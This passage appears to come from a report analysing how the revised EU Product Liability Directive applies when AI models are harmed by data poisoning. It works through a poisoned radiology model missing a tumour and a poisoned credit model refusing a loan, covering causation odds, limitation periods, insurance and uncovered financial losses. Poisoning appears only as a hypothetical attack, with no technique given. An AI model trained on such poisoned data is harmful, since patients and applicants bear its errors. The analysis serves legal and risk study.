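Suppose a vendor puts a radiology model on the EU market in January 2027. The vendor retrains the model on poisoned images in 2028, and the model misses a patient's tumour that year. A doctor finds the cancer in 2030, and investigators discover the poisoning in 2031.

The patient has suffered a personal injury, so the directive applies. In the earlier lung-cancer example, poisoning raised the number of missed cancers in the targeted group from 32 to 80 a year. If the patient belongs to that group, the chance that the poisoning caused the delay is 48 in 80, or 60%. A 60% chance might not satisfy a court that normally requires a high degree of probability, but it could be enough to show a likely cause.

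This percentage depends on the guess that radiologists fail to catch half of the model's extra misses. The chance falls to 38% if they fail to catch only 20%, and rises to 71% if they fail to catch 80%. The uncertainty in the cost estimate therefore affects whether the patient can use the presumption. A vendor that kept a clean version of the model could rebut the presumption by showing that the clean version also misses the tumour.

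A presumption can also make the vendor pay for more or less harm than it caused. If courts accepted the claims of all 80 patients in a year, the vendor would pay for 32 delays that would have happened anyway. If they rejected all 80, it would pay nothing for the 48 delays it caused. National law determines how courts calculate compensation, so courts in some countries may award a share of the damages based on the probability that the vendor caused the delay.

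The patient also has to sue in time.

| Limit | When it starts | When it ends in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | When the patient knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable | 2034 |
| 10 years | When the product goes on the market | January 2037 |
| 25 years | The same date, for injuries that are slow to appear | January 2052 |

The 25-year limit is new, and it applies only if the patient could not sue within ten years because the injury was slow to appear. The provision does not mention defects that were discovered late. If the patient learned of the cancer in 2030 but nobody discovered the poisoning until 2038, the claim would probably be too late. The directive therefore allows more time for a long outcome lag than for a long detection delay. If the 2028 retraining counted as a substantial modification, a new ten-year period would start then, but this would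 help the patient only slightly.

These limits also make claims-made insurance awkward for vendors. To be covered for this patient's claim in 2031, the vendor needs a policy that year with a retroactive date no later than the first mistake. It might have to keep renewing such cover until 2052. If the vendor has gone out of business by then, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, but the directive does not require them to.

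### A refused loan under the directive

If a poisoned credit model refuses someone a loan, that person usually has no claim under the directive, however strong the evidence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It explicitly excludes purely financial losses, such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan. Discrimination and privacy violations do not trigger liability by themselves either.

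| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's lost earnings after a delayed cancer diagnosis | Yes, as a result of injury |
| A tenant's furniture, ruined by a broken boiler | Yes, as private property |
| A landlord company's damaged boiler | No, because only natural persons can claim for their own losses |
| A refused applicant's extra interest | No, as a purely financial loss |
| A lender's losses on wrongly approved loans | No, for both of these reasons |

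An applicant who develops a medically recognised psychological illness after being refused a loan could claim for the illness and the resulting losses. It would be hard to prove that the refusal caused the illness, because people who need a loan often have other worries. The applicant may also be able to claim under a contract, data-protection rules or national liability law, since the directive does not affect such claims, but would have to meet the requirements of those laws without the directive's presumptions.

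Liability under the directive is therefore a poor estimate of the total cost of a poisoned model. The same attack could cause €1 million in injuries and €50 million in unfair interest payments, and the directive would cover only the injuries.

### National laws are still catching up

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 EU countries must have in force by 9 December 2026. In June, about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm Wolf Theiss describes uneven progress in its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) and expects some procedural rules to differ between countries. Differences in how courts order disclosure could matter a great deal to someone who needs a developer's training records.

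If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The patient must rely on existing national law, which courts interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

The first judgments will also take time because the rules cover only new products. A model marketed in 2027 and poisoned in 2028 might not cause a recognised injury until 2030, and a court case could last several more years. Until courts rule, insurers will have to guess what judges will accept as a "likely" cause.
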